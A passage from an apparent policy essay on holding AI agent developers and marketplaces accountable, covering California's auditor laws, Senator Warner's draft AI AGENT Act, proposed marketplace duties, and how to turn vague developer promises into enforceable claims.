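Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act target large companies that develop the most powerful models. Neither covers a hobbyist who rents one of those models and adds a prompt and three tools. Her users may benefit if the model becomes safer, but neither law gives them a way to know whether her guardrail runs.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that take a different approach. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems and models. According to its author's announcement on the California Senate website, the law takes effect on 1 January, and a state agency will set requirements for the organizations' expertise and methods. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

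A small developer could use this system, because it covers AI systems as well as the models inside them. The registry might also help users tell a real auditor from an invented one. But assessments are optional under SB 813, and a developer who wants one may find it too expensive if it is priced like existing certificates.

In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, a California Assembly committee describes two kinds of audit, one that checks compliance with state law and one that applies an advanced safety standard. An agent whose fact-checker never runs could still pass the first kind if no state law requires a fact-checker.

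Technical standards could eventually fill part of this gap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose standards are usually voluntary, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took comments on agent security until 9 March. Bouzoukas argued that this work should cover what marketplaces must do as well as how models behave. It is unclear when the initiative will produce a standard that a marketplace could require.

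### A federal bill written for agents

Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) describes the AI AGENT Act as the first federal bill to deal with AI that acts as well as advises. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported that it was pending in a Senate committee. The bill would let people appoint agents to act for them on large online platforms and impose duties on those agents' providers.

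An earlier draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers. An agent would have to protect the user's data, avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, and keep records that the user can ask to see. It could not sell the user's data or use it for advertising, and its terms of service could not waive any of these duties. It would need the user's specific permission to pass work to someone else's agent, and that agent would owe the user the same duties.

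With duties like these, a user would depend much less on what the developer chooses to claim. A provider that promised nothing about privacy could still be punished for selling a user's conversation. Each affected user would also count as a separate violation, so fines would grow with the number of users affected, as the gain from lying does.

Under the draft, the FTC could let small providers register by vouching for themselves, but the agency or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. Even a person who runs an agent only for herself would count as a provider and have to register.

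Certification would create a presumption that a provider complies, which others could rebut with evidence. The FTC couldn't recognise a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. This would keep certifiers from depending on one large client, but developers could still choose and pay their own certifiers.

The bill also wouldn't cover every agent. The financial-news assistant that only answers questions on Telegram would seem to fall outside it, unless it also managed the user's account on a covered platform. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands its user. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected, she still wouldn't know whether she, the hotel, the platform or the provider has to pay.

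### What marketplaces could have to do

Bouzoukas proposes making marketplaces responsible for what they distribute. He describes a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier finds that a confidential attachment has been forwarded, and nobody can establish which extension ran or who published it. He argues that a marketplace should be able to show from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it was stopped.

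To make this possible, marketplaces would verify publishers and track versions, and each extension would come with a plain-language description of what it can access. Risky actions would be restricted by default. Users would get a readable history of what an extension did, and marketplaces could switch it off remotely and notify everyone affected. Marketplaces would publish the share of their extensions that have verified publishers and clear disclosures. Governments could require some of this through consumer law, or refuse to buy agents from marketplaces that don't comply.

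The duties would work well for installed extensions. A user could see in her activity history that a calendar tool had opened her contacts, and a working shut-off would limit the damage during an investigation. For a hosted agent, the marketplace can remove the listing and cut off access to connected accounts, but the user could see in her history only that the agent received her question, not whether Loki checked the answer.

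One objection to these duties is the burden they impose. Bouzoukas thinks smaller marketplaces can manage the basic duties, and some are easy. A developer needs only a few minutes to list the permissions her skill requires. Keeping reliable activity records is harder and creates a privacy risk, because a log of everything an agent did may contain the emails and account numbers the user wanted to protect. A volunteer registry might close rather than take on that work and risk.

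A more serious objection is that a marketplace with the power to disable any extension can also disable one that competes with its own products and call it a security measure. Bouzoukas himself warns that minimum standards can keep out competitors if compliance becomes a proprietary badge. Warner's draft partly addresses this for the large platforms it covers. A platform that shuts out an agent on security grounds must explain why, report the denial to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can then appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the denial was arbitrary. Agent marketplaces could adopt the same procedure while keeping the power to block obvious malware immediately.

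Developers abroad may be beyond the reach of any of these rules. An American court order has little effect on a developer whose country won't enforce it and who has no assets elsewhere. The marketplace can still withhold her payments, remove her listing or require a representative in the buyer's country. But if the law makes marketplaces pay for the harm that unreachable developers cause, the cheapest response is to exclude all unknown foreign developers, including honest ones.

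### Making a promise specific enough to break

A developer who makes specific public promises is easier to hold to account. A regulator would struggle to act on "We take accuracy seriously" because it is hard to disprove. The table shows how a developer could turn such statements into claims a regulator could enforce.

| Vague promise | Specific promise | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| We take accuracy seriously | Loki checks every answer, and the assistant withholds any answer that it flags | Gaps in the log of checks |
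| We respect your privacy | We delete conversations after 30 days and never sell them | Old conversations in a backup, or a buyer's invoice |
| Our assistant is tested | A named assessor tested this version on 4 May and published the result | No matching record from the assessor |

If a developer breaks a specific promise, she has made a false factual claim. Ordinary deception law covers this, so no new AI statute is needed. Similarly, under EU law, a business can be liable for breaking a code of conduct if it has told consumers it is bound by the code and the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational.

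The Consumer Reports workshop on loyal agents drew on one such commitment, the GliaNet Fiduciaries Pledge. Participants disagreed about what loyalty means, which shows why the wording matters. A promise never to accept payment for recommending a company leaves much less room for argument than a promise to be "loyal".

The same applies to assessors. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe, the privacy certifier whose seals Edelman studied, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. The agency only had to prove that TRUSTe hadn't done what it said it did, not that any certified website was unsafe.

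However, a developer who makes a precise pledge and accidentally breaks it is much easier to accuse of deception than one who pledges nothing specific. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an honest developer to stay vague, and users would learn even less. Marketplaces could counter this by offering a few standard pledges and clearly marking agents whose developers have made none of them.

A developer can also pledge to provide evidence for her claims. If she says she deletes conversations, for example, she can promise to keep deletion logs and open them to a named assessor twice a year. If she then refuses the assessor access, everyone can see that she has broken her promise.
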